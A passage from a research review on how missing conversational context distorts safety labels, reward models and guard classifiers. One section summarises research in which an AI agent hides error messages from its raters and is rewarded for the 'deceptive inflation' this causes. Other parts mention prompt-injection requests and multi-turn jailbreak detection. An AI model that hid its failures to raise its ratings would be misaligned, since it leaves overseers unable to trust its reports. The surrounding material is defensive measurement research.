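A label that changes when raters see the context does not prove that the context changed anyone's mind, because raters disagree with each other about the same text, and the same person may answer differently when asked again.

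Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, show how large this effect can be for chatbot prompts. Six university students relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix without seeing the original labels or any context. For each prompt, they wrote one sentence on what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers reduced to safe or harmful. The new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of prompts, while 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

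With no context added, 27.5% of labels changed, over five times the rate on Wikipedia when context was added. The comparison is unfair to WildGuardMix because Ferrao and colleagues chose hard cases. They trained three classifiers on part of the dataset and kept the prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 35% and 65%. Of the selected prompts, 70.1% were labeled adversarial in the original dataset, meaning that the writer had tried to disguise the request. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of these prompts, compared with 7.0% of the rest. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the disguise fooled automated labelers more than it fooled people.

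The new labels are also imperfect. When several students labeled the same prompt, their agreement on whether it was safe or harmful had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a controlled comparison, training a classifier on the new labels instead of the old ones raised its average F1 slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811. These results suggest that the relabeling fixed some real errors but also introduced some noise.

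Small panels are a large source of such noise. Suppose three people in ten would call a comment toxic, with or without context. The majority of a three-person panel will call it toxic about 22% of the time, so two panels will give it different labels about a third of the time. With panels of 21, they would differ about 5% of the time. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used panels of three, as did Menini and others, so some of the changes they counted must come from borderline comments like this one.

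Anuchitanukul and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of change. One of them read all 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed and judged why each label had changed. Context had been necessary in 55% of cases. In 21%, the first-round raters had made a mistake that was clear from the tweet alone. In another 10%, the second-round raters were wrong, perhaps because the tone of the conversation had influenced them. The remaining 14% were unclear even with the context, so the choice of label was arbitrary.

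About 6.6% of all tweets remain (55% of their 12%), which is close to the figures from Wikipedia and the news sites. But those figures haven't been sorted this way, and might shrink too if they were. The sorting also depends on the opinion of one reader, who could see both labels. A second context-free panel would be a better control. Changes between the two context-free panels would measure the noise, and any changes beyond that would measure the effect of context. For the news comments, anyone with the individual votes could approximate this by splitting the ten context-free raters into two panels of five.

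Agreement between raters is another check on whether context helps, and the YouTube raters agreed more when they had it. Ljubešić and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The median rose from 0.582 without context to 0.617 with it, and eight of the ten students agreed more with the other students. Agreement rose more for replies (from 0.548 to 0.600) than for the comments that opened a thread (from 0.607 to 0.617), as one would expect if replies depend more on what came before. The students did the in-context round first, so practice would have favored the context-free round.

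Agreement among the Reddit raters fell when they saw context. Kappa dropped from 0.36 to 0.20 in the batch that Madhyastha and colleagues used to compare men and women, and from 0.22 to 0.10 in the batch for age groups. These raters were crowdworkers given a deliberately broad definition of toxicity, and the context added a picture and a headline that they could also react to, whereas the YouTube raters were experienced students with shared guidelines. More context seems to improve agreement when raters already know what they are supposed to judge.

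### When the context is written to matter

Random comments can show how often context matters in ordinary text, but they yield few examples in which it matters a lot. For *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a safe and an unsafe context for each of 450 alarming requests to a chatbot, which makes 900 items. They organized the contexts around contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research that holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on such things as who sends it, who receives it and on what terms.

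About 21 crowdworkers rated each item. Sun and colleagues chose that number with a power analysis, which calculates how many raters an experiment needs to detect an effect of a given size. They found a "substantial and significant" influence of context on people's judgments, with less than a 1 in 10,000 probability that chance alone would produce such a difference. That probability does not measure how many verdicts changed, but readers can count them from the data. According to the project's code page, BriansIDP's *CASE-Bench*, each item comes with the individual votes, the percentage of raters who chose "safe" and the verdict the context was meant to produce. The team kept requests related to crimes against children unsafe in every context, so verdicts in that category could not change.

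Whatever the count, it would not estimate how often context matters in real chats. All of the requests came from Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench*, a collection of unsafe requests for testing whether models refuse, and the designers then wrote a situation in which each request would be acceptable. This shows how context can change the verdict on an alarming request, but it reveals little about bland requests that turn out to be dangerous, like the fifth-turn question about a lamp with a frayed cord.

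Researchers also gave the 900 items to seven language models and compared each model's verdicts with the human majority's. The results below are from Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page.

| Model | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 83.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (a version of Llama 3 70B) | 80.3% |
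| GPT-4o | 77.8% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better. Sun and colleagues found that the mismatches were concentrated in safe contexts, particularly among commercial models. In those contexts, people accepted the explanation for an alarming request more readily than the models did.

A model can agree with people often without using the context. If it ignored the context, it would give the same verdict on both versions of a request, so it would match people on one of the two whenever their verdict changed. If the human majority changed its verdict on 44% of the requests, such a model could still reach 78% agreement, about the same as GPT-4o. The agreement scores therefore mean little unless we also know how often people changed their verdict.

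### Why the estimates are so far apart

The experiments on comments and tweets differ in almost every part of their design, as the table shows.

| Text | Context | Raters | Change with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Wikipedia comments | Title and previous comment | Two separate groups | 5.2% of labels changed |
| 10,000 news-site comments | Previous comment | Two separate projects | 5.3% of labels and 33.9% of scores changed |
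| About 8,000 tweets | One to five earlier tweets | Same group, three months apart | 12% of labels changed |
| 10,759 YouTube comments | Whole thread | Same ten people, never the same comment twice | Unacceptable comments rose from 25.9% to 28.4% |
| 1,500 removed Reddit comments | Title and image of the post | Separate groups | Toxic majorities rose from 28.1% to 31.1% |

Some of the spread comes from how the researchers count changes. On the news sites, a third of scores changed but only a twentieth of labels did, because a score can change, for example from zero of ten votes to one of five, without changing the majority. The YouTube and Reddit figures are net changes. If 100 comments gain the toxic label and 100 others lose it, the net change is zero even though 200 labels changed. The net figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 5.2% from Wikipedia, which counts every changed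 label. The net change there was 2 percentage points.

If one group of raters sees the context and a separate group doesn't, disagreements between the groups add to the effect of context, which should inflate the number of changes. Using the same group for both rounds removes some of this inflation. Yet the same group rated the tweets in both rounds, and the rate of changes was more than twice that found on Wikipedia and the news sites. The choice of raters can't explain that gap, which more likely comes from the text and the longer context. Anuchitanukul and colleagues mention that in the original experiment, the more earlier tweets people saw, the more likely they were to call a tweet non-toxic.

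The 5% figure is probably also too low because raters saw limited context. Ljubešić and colleagues looked at the YouTube comments with the most extreme disagreements, which some raters called acceptable and others called violent. Most of these disagreements depended on the video's topic and the tone of the whole thread rather than on the neighboring comments. Raters who saw only the parent comment, as on Wikipedia and the news sites, would have missed that wider context. Some context isn't in any transcript. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) found that the safety score of the same replies dropped from 5 to 3 out of 7 when evaluators were told about a vulnerable user's circumstances.

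None of these teams took a random sample of later messages from real chatbot conversations and had people rate them with and without the earlier conversation. The rate there could be higher than 5%, since people often write to a chatbot in fragments like "make it shorter" or "what about the other one?" It could also be lower, because most such fragments are harmless whatever came before them. In the existing studies, context seems to change a small minority of all labels and a much larger share of the labels that mark something as harmful, but applying either result to chatbots is still guesswork.

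### Why context did not help the first classifiers

Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that classifiers perform better when they read the context, although they had expected an improvement because context changes so many of the toxic labels. They trained classifiers on their 20,000 comments, using either the context-free or the in-context labels, and gave some of the classifiers the parent comment as well as the target. They tested every classifier against in-context labels. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

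BERT, a small language model, scored 75.9% after training on context-free labels and 73.5% after training on in-context ones. The versions that also received the parent comment scored between 73.3% and 74.6%. With standard errors of up to 3.9 points, these differences are too small to mean much. When the researchers pasted the parent comment in front of the target, Perspective API, trained on millions of comments, rose from 79.3% to 81.9%, and a version of BERT trained on 100,000 outside comments rose from 78.1% to 81.7%. Neither gain was statistically significant.

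Pavlopoulos and colleagues think context-sensitive comments were too rare for the classifiers to learn from, and too rare in the test for failures on them to affect the scores much. The test also included few toxic comments of any kind. Only 151 of the 10,000 in-context comments were toxic and each test used a fifth of them, so every score depended on about 30 toxic comments. A modest benefit from context could easily go undetected in an experiment that small, so the result does not show that context is useless to a classifier.

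The news-site data support this explanation. Xenos and colleagues ran Perspective on the 10,000 posts, with and without the parent, and compared its scores with those of the in-context raters. Over all posts, including the parent made no visible difference to Perspective's errors. Among posts whose sensitivity was at least 0.2 in either direction, the errors were smaller when the parent was included. With or without the parent, the errors grew as sensitivity increased, probably because Perspective was trained on labels from people who never saw a parent.

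They then trained another version of BERT to predict a post's context sensitivity from the post alone, and used it to find the 250 posts most likely to be sensitive among the two million in Civil Comments. People then rated these posts in context. The selected set contained clearly more sensitive posts than a set of 250 random posts, and raters more often said that the parent post had helped them. Few posts in either set had a sensitivity of 0.7 or more. A dataset builder can use this method to collect context-sensitive posts that random sampling mostly misses, but will still find few in which context fully reverses the verdict.

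## How does a missing context bias what a classifier learns?

A classifier that receives only the target message must treat every copy of that message the same way. If some copies are harmful and others aren't, it will be wrong about some of them, no matter how well it is trained or how much data it has. Labeling messages without context adds a second error that more data won't remove either, because the labels reflect the situations annotators imagined instead of the ones users were in.

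### The lowest possible error on a bare message

Let *m* be the target message, *c* its context and *f*(*m*, *c*) the true label. Let *p* be the share of real occurrences of *m* that are harmful. A classifier that sees only *m* can mark it unsafe and be wrong about the harmless occurrences, a share of 1 − *p*. Or it can mark it safe and be wrong about the harmful ones, a share of *p*. Picking a verdict at random each time gives an error rate between the two. The lowest possible error rate on this message is therefore

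min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

The average of this quantity over all messages is the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with a given input. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that trying to improve a model already close to this limit wastes money and energy. But a developer can also change the input. If the context fully determines the label, a classifier that reads both the message and the context could in principle make no errors.

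Suppose a vet's app receives the message "How much would put him to sleep for good?" 1,000 times, and 100 of the senders want to harm a person. (All numbers about this message are invented.) A filter that sees only the message has to give every copy the same label, so it either blocks 900 grieving owners or lets through all 100 dangerous requests. A classifier that reads the conversation and mislabels 5% of each group would block 45 owners and let through 5 dangerous requests.

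Of the two blanket labels, "safe" produces fewer errors, 100 against 900. But those 100 errors are all misses, and a miss here could contribute to a death. If the company considers a miss more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should block the message every time, although it will be wrong in 90% of cases. At exactly nine times, the errors from either blanket label are as bad as 900 false alarms, and those from the in-context classifier are as bad as 90.

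### The same message in a different product

Now suppose a general chatbot receives the same message 1,000 times. Fewer of the senders are asking about pets, and 600 want to harm a person.

| Verdict | Vet's app (100 harmful) | General chatbot (600 harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 900 false alarms | 400 false alarms |
| Always "safe" | 100 misses | 600 misses |
| In context, wrong 5% of the time | 45 false alarms, 5 misses | 20 false alarms, 30 misses |

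The better blanket label has changed from "safe" to "unsafe", though the message and the policy are the same. A context-free label that suits one product can therefore be the worse choice in another. In-context labels carry over more easily, because moving between products changes *p* but not *f*(*m*, *c*). For example, a threat against a brother-in-law is unsafe in both products.

The in-context classifier makes 50 errors in both products only because it is equally good at recognizing both kinds of user. If it instead wrongly blocked 2% of the owners and missed 32% of the people with a grudge, it would still make 50 errors in the vet's app (18 false alarms and 32 misses), but it would make 200 in the general chatbot. A developer who tested it only in the vet's app would not notice the high miss rate from the total number of errors.

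Reading the context can also increase total errors when harm is very rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages in the vet's app were harmful, a classifier that always answered "safe" would miss all 10. The in-context classifier would catch nearly all of them but raise about 50 false alarms. It would be worth using only if a miss were at least five times as bad as a false alarm.

### Annotators imagine a mix of their own

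An annotator with a file of bare messages doesn't know *p*. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* is one place where this shows up in practice:

 over half of the sentences about autistic people that its annotators found hard to label needed more context. The 2025 study calls for research into how annotators work out the context for themselves.

Let *q* be the share of annotators who picture a harmful situation when they read the message. A majority vote labels it unsafe whenever *q* is above one half, whatever the value of *p*. If 70% of annotators think of a quarrel, perhaps because they know they are working on a safety dataset and expect bad requests, the label is "unsafe", and in the vet's app it is wrong 900 times in 1,000. Without context, even the best label would be wrong 100 times, and the other 800 errors come from imagining the wrong mix of users.

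For most messages, *p* and *q* are close. For example, nearly everyone who asks how to boil an egg is harmless, and nearly every annotator assumes so. Context-free labels work well for such messages, so classifiers trained on these labels are still useful. The labels fail when *p* and *q* are on opposite sides of 0.5.

Keeping the individual votes doesn't solve the problem. A classifier trained on them learns *q*, so it would give the message a 70% probability of harm when the true figure in the vet's app is 10%. Researchers also can't use split votes to estimate the lowest possible error, because the votes reflect how uncertain annotators were given only what they could see. Ushio and colleagues describe this problem in CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with 47 to 63 human labels each. People labeled shrunken photographs, whereas the original dataset's labels came from searches for full-size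 images. The disagreement among these people implied a "lowest possible" error higher than an existing model had already achieved. With safety labels, the estimate can also be too low. If every annotator pictures the quarrel, their votes agree and the estimated lowest error is zero.

### How this differs from random mistakes

Classifiers can learn well from labels with random mistakes. Suppose annotators see the whole conversation but misclick at random, reversing 20% of their labels. Among the dog owners' messages, 80% still have the label "safe", so a classifier with enough examples learns the right answer. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) calls this property immunity. It holds when mistakes are equally likely for every message and every true label, and less common than correct labels.

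Context-free labels have no such protection. With 70% of annotators picturing a quarrel, a thousand labels or a million give the same wrong majority, and extra data only measure the 70% more precisely. Zhu and colleagues measure how useful a noisy label is by its *relative signal strength*. For two classes, and in the notation used here, this is

(*q* − ½) / (*p* − ½), or zero if the result is negative

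In the vet's app, *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.7, so the strength is zero. If only 30% of annotators had pictured a quarrel, the strength would be 0.5, and the majority label would be right for most users.

Zhu and colleagues then prove a limit on learning from such labels. Suppose the majority label is wrong for messages that make up 2% of traffic. In the worst case, no method trained only on these labels can get closer than 1 percentage point to the lowest possible error rate, however much data it has. Ordinary training that ignores the noise stays within 2 points of that rate, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, similarly conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data. For safety datasets, labels assigned in context could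 serve as the clean examples.

Many methods for correcting noisy labels make such an assumption. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that, for any given input, the rate at which safe items are labeled unsafe and the rate at which unsafe items are labeled safe add up to less than 1, which means a label still carries some information about the truth once the input is known. For the message about "him", annotators mark 70% of the safe copies unsafe and 30% of the unsafe copies safe. Annotators who see identical text cannot treat the two kinds of copy differently, so these rates add up to 1 and the label carries no information about which user sent the message.

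For the same reason, a developer can't fix the problem just by giving the classifier the conversation during training. If the labels are still assigned without it, 70% of the copies that follow a talk with the vet are marked unsafe, and so are 70% of those that follow a quarrel, so the classifier fits the labels best by ignoring the conversation.

### Why more annotators do not help

When most annotators imagine the wrong context, adding more of them makes the wrong label more likely. If 70% of people picture a quarrel and judge the message unsafe, a majority vote of three annotators labels it unsafe 78% of the time, and a majority vote of 21 does so 97% of the time.

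Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, explain why averaging removes some errors and leaves others. They model a label as the truth plus three errors:

label = truth + item error + annotator error + passing error

The item error comes from something in the text that makes it hard for every annotator to label. The annotator error is a person's stable tendency, such as strictness, and the passing error comes from things like fatigue. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, and every annotator reads the message as a threat, the item error is 1 for each of the 900 dog owners' messages and 0 for the rest. A larger panel averages out the effects of strictness and fatigue, but the item error stays the same because every annotator shares it.

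Philosophers have studied the same problem in juries. Under the classical Condorcet jury theorem, if jurors judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) instead assumes that all jurors see the same body of evidence, so they can all be misled by it. As the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

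The only evidence annotators have is the bare message. Someone who knew the vet's app well would read it as a question about a pet and be right 90% of the time, and a huge panel of such people would do no better. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. Annotators who mostly picture a quarrel break this assumption too, and a huge panel of them would be right only 10% of the time. Spiekermann concludes in *Jury theorems* that huge groups are fallible in almost all real applications.

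### When context is worth having

Context is worth collecting if it still tells us something about the label once we know the message. *Conditional mutual information* measures how much:

I(*Y*; *C* | *M*) = H(*Y* | *M*) − H(*Y* | *M*, *C*)

Here *Y* is the true label, *M* the message and *C* the context. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The formula takes the uncertainty about the label given the message alone and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when the context is also known. For the message about "him", context removes all the uncertainty, which is 0.47 bits in the vet's app and 0.97 bits in the general chatbot. If the user had written "How much would the vet give my dog to put him to sleep?", the context would add very little.

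A positive value does not guarantee fewer errors. Suppose the only context in the vet's app is the time of day, and 20% of the messages sent at night are harmful, compared with 5% of those sent during the day. The time is informative, but "safe" is the more likely label both day and night, so the number of errors stays the same. Knowing the time could still change the decision of a company that blocks any message with more than a 15% chance of harm.

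A classifier can also report accurate probabilities without telling users apart. If 10% of the copies of the message in the vet's app are harmful, a classifier that gives every copy a 10% chance of harm is *calibrated*, even though it gives the dog's owner and the man with the grudge the same score. Checking calibration therefore won't reveal that the classifier lacks context.

### When one score has to serve several contexts

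Developers also train chatbots on comparisons, in which a rater sees two replies to a prompt and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score replies, so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply a rater would choose. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

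Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what a reward model learns when the data contain *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the raters' choices but is not an input to the model. Safety data can acquire hidden context in two ways. Raters may see a full conversation when the dataset keeps only the last message, or they may see only that message and each imagine a different situation.

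The reward model provably ranks replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another reply. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that, with unlimited data, the learned scores reproduce each reply's overall share of wins. That share always rises with the score, so both put the replies in the same order.

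Borda count records which reply people prefer but not how much the choice matters. Suppose raters see the full conversations from the vet's app, the reward model receives only the message, and three replies are possible.

| Reply | Value to the owner (90%) | Value after the quarrel (10%) | Comparisons won | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 10 | −1,000 | 90% | −91 |
| Ask who "him" is | 8 | −1 | 50% | 7.1 |
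| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 |

Asking has the highest average value, but answering in full wins the most comparisons, so the chatbot learns to answer everyone. If 70% of the comparisons came from raters who pictured a quarrel, refusing would win 70% of its comparisons and the chatbot would learn to refuse everyone. Asking wins exactly half of its comparisons in both cases, because raters who pictured the owners prefer it to refusing and raters who pictured a quarrel prefer it to answering in full. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example with the same pattern, in which the option with the highest total value is not the best for any single query and loses on Borda count by 3 points to 4.

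Borda count can also pick a different winner than majority rule. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank the colors blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Blue is the majority's first choice, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6 because nobody ranks it last. Without green, blue would beat red. In safety data, how replies rank can similarly depend on which other replies they were compared with.

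The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real datasets are finite and usually compare replies sampled from a few chatbots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* relaxes the assumption about pairs by defining the Borda count over whatever distribution the replies come from, but it still assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted model.

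The theorem fits the labels used to train guard classifiers even less closely, because annotators mark one item at a time instead of comparing items. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted by least squares to numerical ratings learns their average instead of a Borda count. For safe-or-unsafe labels, that average is the share of "unsafe" votes. A guard classifier therefore avoids the peculiarities of Borda count but still learns an average over the mix of contexts that annotators imagined.

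Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons rank replies by average value if the hidden context acts like independent random noise with the same distribution for every reply, under a mild condition on the noise. Missing conversations don't act like such noise. In the table, a refusal has the same value in both situations, while the value of a full answer changes from 10 to −1,000. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the Borda result to safety preferences gathered from a crowd. Under Borda count, if every context favors the same one of two behaviors, the learned score does too, so judgments that hold in every situation can survive the loss of context. Judgments that depend on the situation may not.

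*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a user's circumstances can influence both what they ask and which reply they prefer. A model may then attribute to a reply's wording an effect caused by the circumstances. The remedy the paper describes is to adjust for those circumstances, which requires a record of them.

### Detecting hidden context from the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues also designed reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something outside the data affects the judgments. They summarize this with *r*², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains.

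They tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. When they mixed the two halves, the instruction each rater had followed became hidden context. In one version of the method, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture.

They then gave the reward models pairs of replies to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of pairs. Another version of their method, which scored each reply by the low end of its predicted range, did so in 13.4%. This version was 66.2% accurate at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Scoring replies cautiously reduces some harm, but it doesn't recover the missing context, so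 the reward model still can't identify which user is asking. The method also depends on annotators disagreeing. If they all picture the same quarrel, the predicted range can be narrow even when the label is wrong for every dog owner.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite situation, in which the AI system sees the full context and the rater doesn't. In their example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log of its work. The agent can hide error messages, so a log without errors may mean that a step failed or that the agent never tried it. If the rater assumes the agent never tried the step, training rewards the agent for hiding errors.

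In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened and judges the average value under that belief. Applied to a reply *r* to a bare message, this gives

rating(*r*) = Σ *b*(*c*) × *v*(*r*, *c*)

where *b*(*c*) is the probability the rater gives to context *c*, and *v*(*r*, *c*) is the reply's value in that context. Suppose a full answer is worth +1 to a dog's owner and −1 after a quarrel, and a refusal is worth the reverse. A rater who thinks a quarrel is 70% likely gives the answer −0.4 and the refusal +0.4. With the vet's app's real mix, the answer is worth +0.8 and the refusal −0.8.

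Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such ratings produces a suboptimal policy, and the optimal policy does not get the highest ratings, the trained policy has at least one of two faults relative to the optimal one. *Deceptive inflation* means that it earns higher ratings while making raters overestimate it more. *Overjustification* means that it makes raters underestimate it less but performs worse. In another of their examples, the agent fills the log with details that the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work. A chatbot whose raters see only single replies might similarly learn to begin every answer by restating that the user's dog is dying, which would reassure the rater but be unpleasant for the owner.

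The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The wider model has one rater with fixed values, who chooses more reliably when the gap in value is larger. Real safety data come from many raters with different beliefs and values. A guard classifier also doesn't write the replies that annotators judge, so it can't influence how those replies look. The result about deception therefore applies to chatbots and agents trained on the ratings, and only the formula for the ratings applies to guard classifiers.

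*RLHS* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that RLHF can go wrong whenever raters are very uncertain about what they are seeing or what will happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) bounds the error of the trained policy by the gap between the raters' beliefs about the AI agent and an ideal set of beliefs. Its human study found that raters' beliefs significantly affect their preferences and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. The study looked at beliefs about the agent's abilities, but telling annotators that a message came from a vet's app might similarly bring their imagined mix closer to the real one.

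If developers knew what raters believed, they could try to infer the raters' values from the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three cases, one of them by luck. The method can fail even when the beliefs are known exactly, because different values can produce the same rating. For example, the full answer's rating of −0.4 fits a reply that is good for the dog's owner and bad after a quarrel, or one that is mildly bad in both cases.

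*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a condition under which this ambiguity disappears. It describes each situation by the features that matter to the rater. The rater's beliefs about the material they see must, taken together, cover every mix of features that can occur. Annotators who see only the message can't tell whether "him" is a dog or a brother-in-law, so their single rating blends the values for the two cases. A second rating of the same reply, from annotators who can see that "him" is a dog, would be enough to separate those values.

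## Do guard classifiers judge better when they are given the context?

Some guard classifiers judge better with context, depending on their training data. Guards trained on exchanges or whole conversations can improve a lot, but longer input often doesn't help a guard trained on single messages, and the extra text can mislead it. Most published comparisons change the guard, its training data and its input all at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the earlier turns.

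### What a guard can read, and what it costs

A developer can send a guard classifier anything from the user's last message to the entire chat. The averages from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, show roughly how wide that range is.

| What the guard reads | Tokens in an average ShareChat conversation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Last user message | 135 | The reply and everything earlier |
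| Last request and its reply | 1,250 | Everything earlier |
| All user messages, without replies | About 620 | Every reply |
| Whole transcript | About 5,800 | Only what was never in the chat |
| A summary of each message | Up to 5,800, each read once | Whatever the summaries drop |

A guard that reads only the user's message can run before the chatbot starts to answer. One that reads the reply has to wait for it, and if it blocks the reply, the company has paid for text that nobody sees. Mishra and colleagues, who distinguished harmful requests from unsafe exchanges, found that guards trained on complete replies scored about 85–95% as high after reading the first 30% of a reply as after reading all of it. By then the user may have seen some harmful text, unless the product holds back the start of the reply.

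Reading whole transcripts takes a lot of computation because most language models compare every token with every other token, so doubling the length quadruples that part of the work. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each. Joined together, they require about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the model, but only about 1.6 million if the model processes them separately. A guard that reads the transcript also has to run again after every exchange. Unless the software stores its earlier computations, the guard reads 11,000 tokens in total over ten exchanges of 200 tokens, although the finished chat has only 2,000.

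*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) saves tokens by reducing the transcript to a list of the user's messages and discarding the replies. On one set of long test conversations, this cut the average input from 3,231 tokens to 173.

Another way is to summarize each message as it arrives. Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a detector that converts each message into a list of 768 numbers. A small second network then processes the lists in sequence and can refer back to individual words. The detector uses at most 256 tokens of each message, so it would miss more than three-quarters of an average ShareChat reply, which is 1,115 tokens long.

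Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, go further and reduce each turn to eight numbers. These include how far the topic has moved from the opening, how much information about people or organizations has been revealed, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often. Their network, CRA-Net, needs only 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn chat. But calculating three of the eight numbers takes 73 milliseconds per turn at that length and 1.7 seconds per turn at 128 turns, because the code recalculates them over the growing history. They also timed a small version of Llama Guard 3, which reads the whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds, so using the eight numbers saves little or no time at that length.

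### Does the reply change the verdict?

In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues published a comparison of labels on requests and labels on exchanges. They put about 6,000 requests to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and got 41,944 usable pairs of request and reply. Each request already had a label from its source dataset. A language model then judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. Two people checked 1,050 of the pairs and agreed with the model on 95% and 93% of them. The request labels matched the exchange labels on only 50.46% of all pairs, with a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance.

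The low agreement between request labels and exchange labels mostly reflects how rarely the models complied. The source datasets marked 53% of the requests as malicious, but only 3.66% of the exchanges were harmful, so the two sets of labels could match on at most about 50.7% of pairs, and they came close to that limit. The published figures also imply that about 97% of the harmful replies followed a request marked malicious. Requests marked malicious led to a harmful reply about 7% of the time, compared with well under 1% for requests marked benign. A malicious label is therefore a useful warning, but it poorly predicts whether any single reply will be harmful.

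"Malicious" also has two meanings in these data. For 520 requests, it means that the user asked for something harmful. For the other 2,658, or 84% of the total, it means prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Someone who tells a translation tool to forget its instructions and write a poem has attempted an injection even though the poem harms nobody, so a harmless reply to an injection doesn't contradict the "malicious" label.

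A harmful request is still correctly labeled harmful when the model refuses it, and the company may still want to know who sent it. The company can use a label on the request to decide how to treat the user, and a label on the whole exchange to decide whether to show the reply.

The study shows that whether a request gets a harmful reply depends on which model answers. At least one of the seven models gave a harmful reply to 509 of the requests, exactly one did to 159, and all seven did to only 18. A label based on the request alone could not predict which model would fail. The models were fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for large commercial models.

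Mishra and colleagues then tested five guards with and without the reply, measuring the area under the precision–recall curve (*AUPRC*). The curve plots precision against recall as a developer changes the score at which a guard blocks something. Lowering that score raises recall and usually reduces precision. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect guard scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.036 here, the share of items that were harmful.

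| Guard | Off the shelf, request only | Off the shelf, with reply | Fine-tuned, reply withheld | Fine-tuned, with reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |

The fine-tuned Llama Guard 3's score drops from 0.885 to 0.052 without the reply, which is hardly better than guessing. But it was fine-tuned on complete exchanges, so the test removed part of the input it had learned to rely on. The other four guards were trained the same way and still scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the request alone. This shows that the requests carry information, so the drop mostly reflects how Llama Guard handles incomplete input.

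The results for the other four guards better show how much the reply helps. Including it raised their scores by 0.19 to 0.31 and their precision from 46–49% to 58–64%, so a smaller share of the exchanges they blocked were safe. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the study includes no guard trained on requests alone, which a developer would build to screen requests.

The labels in this experiment covered the reply as well as the request, so a guard that saw only the request was missing half of what it had to judge. ToxicChat instead tested whether adding the reply helps a guard judge the request, and found almost no benefit. Neither dataset contains earlier turns, so neither can show whether chat history helps.

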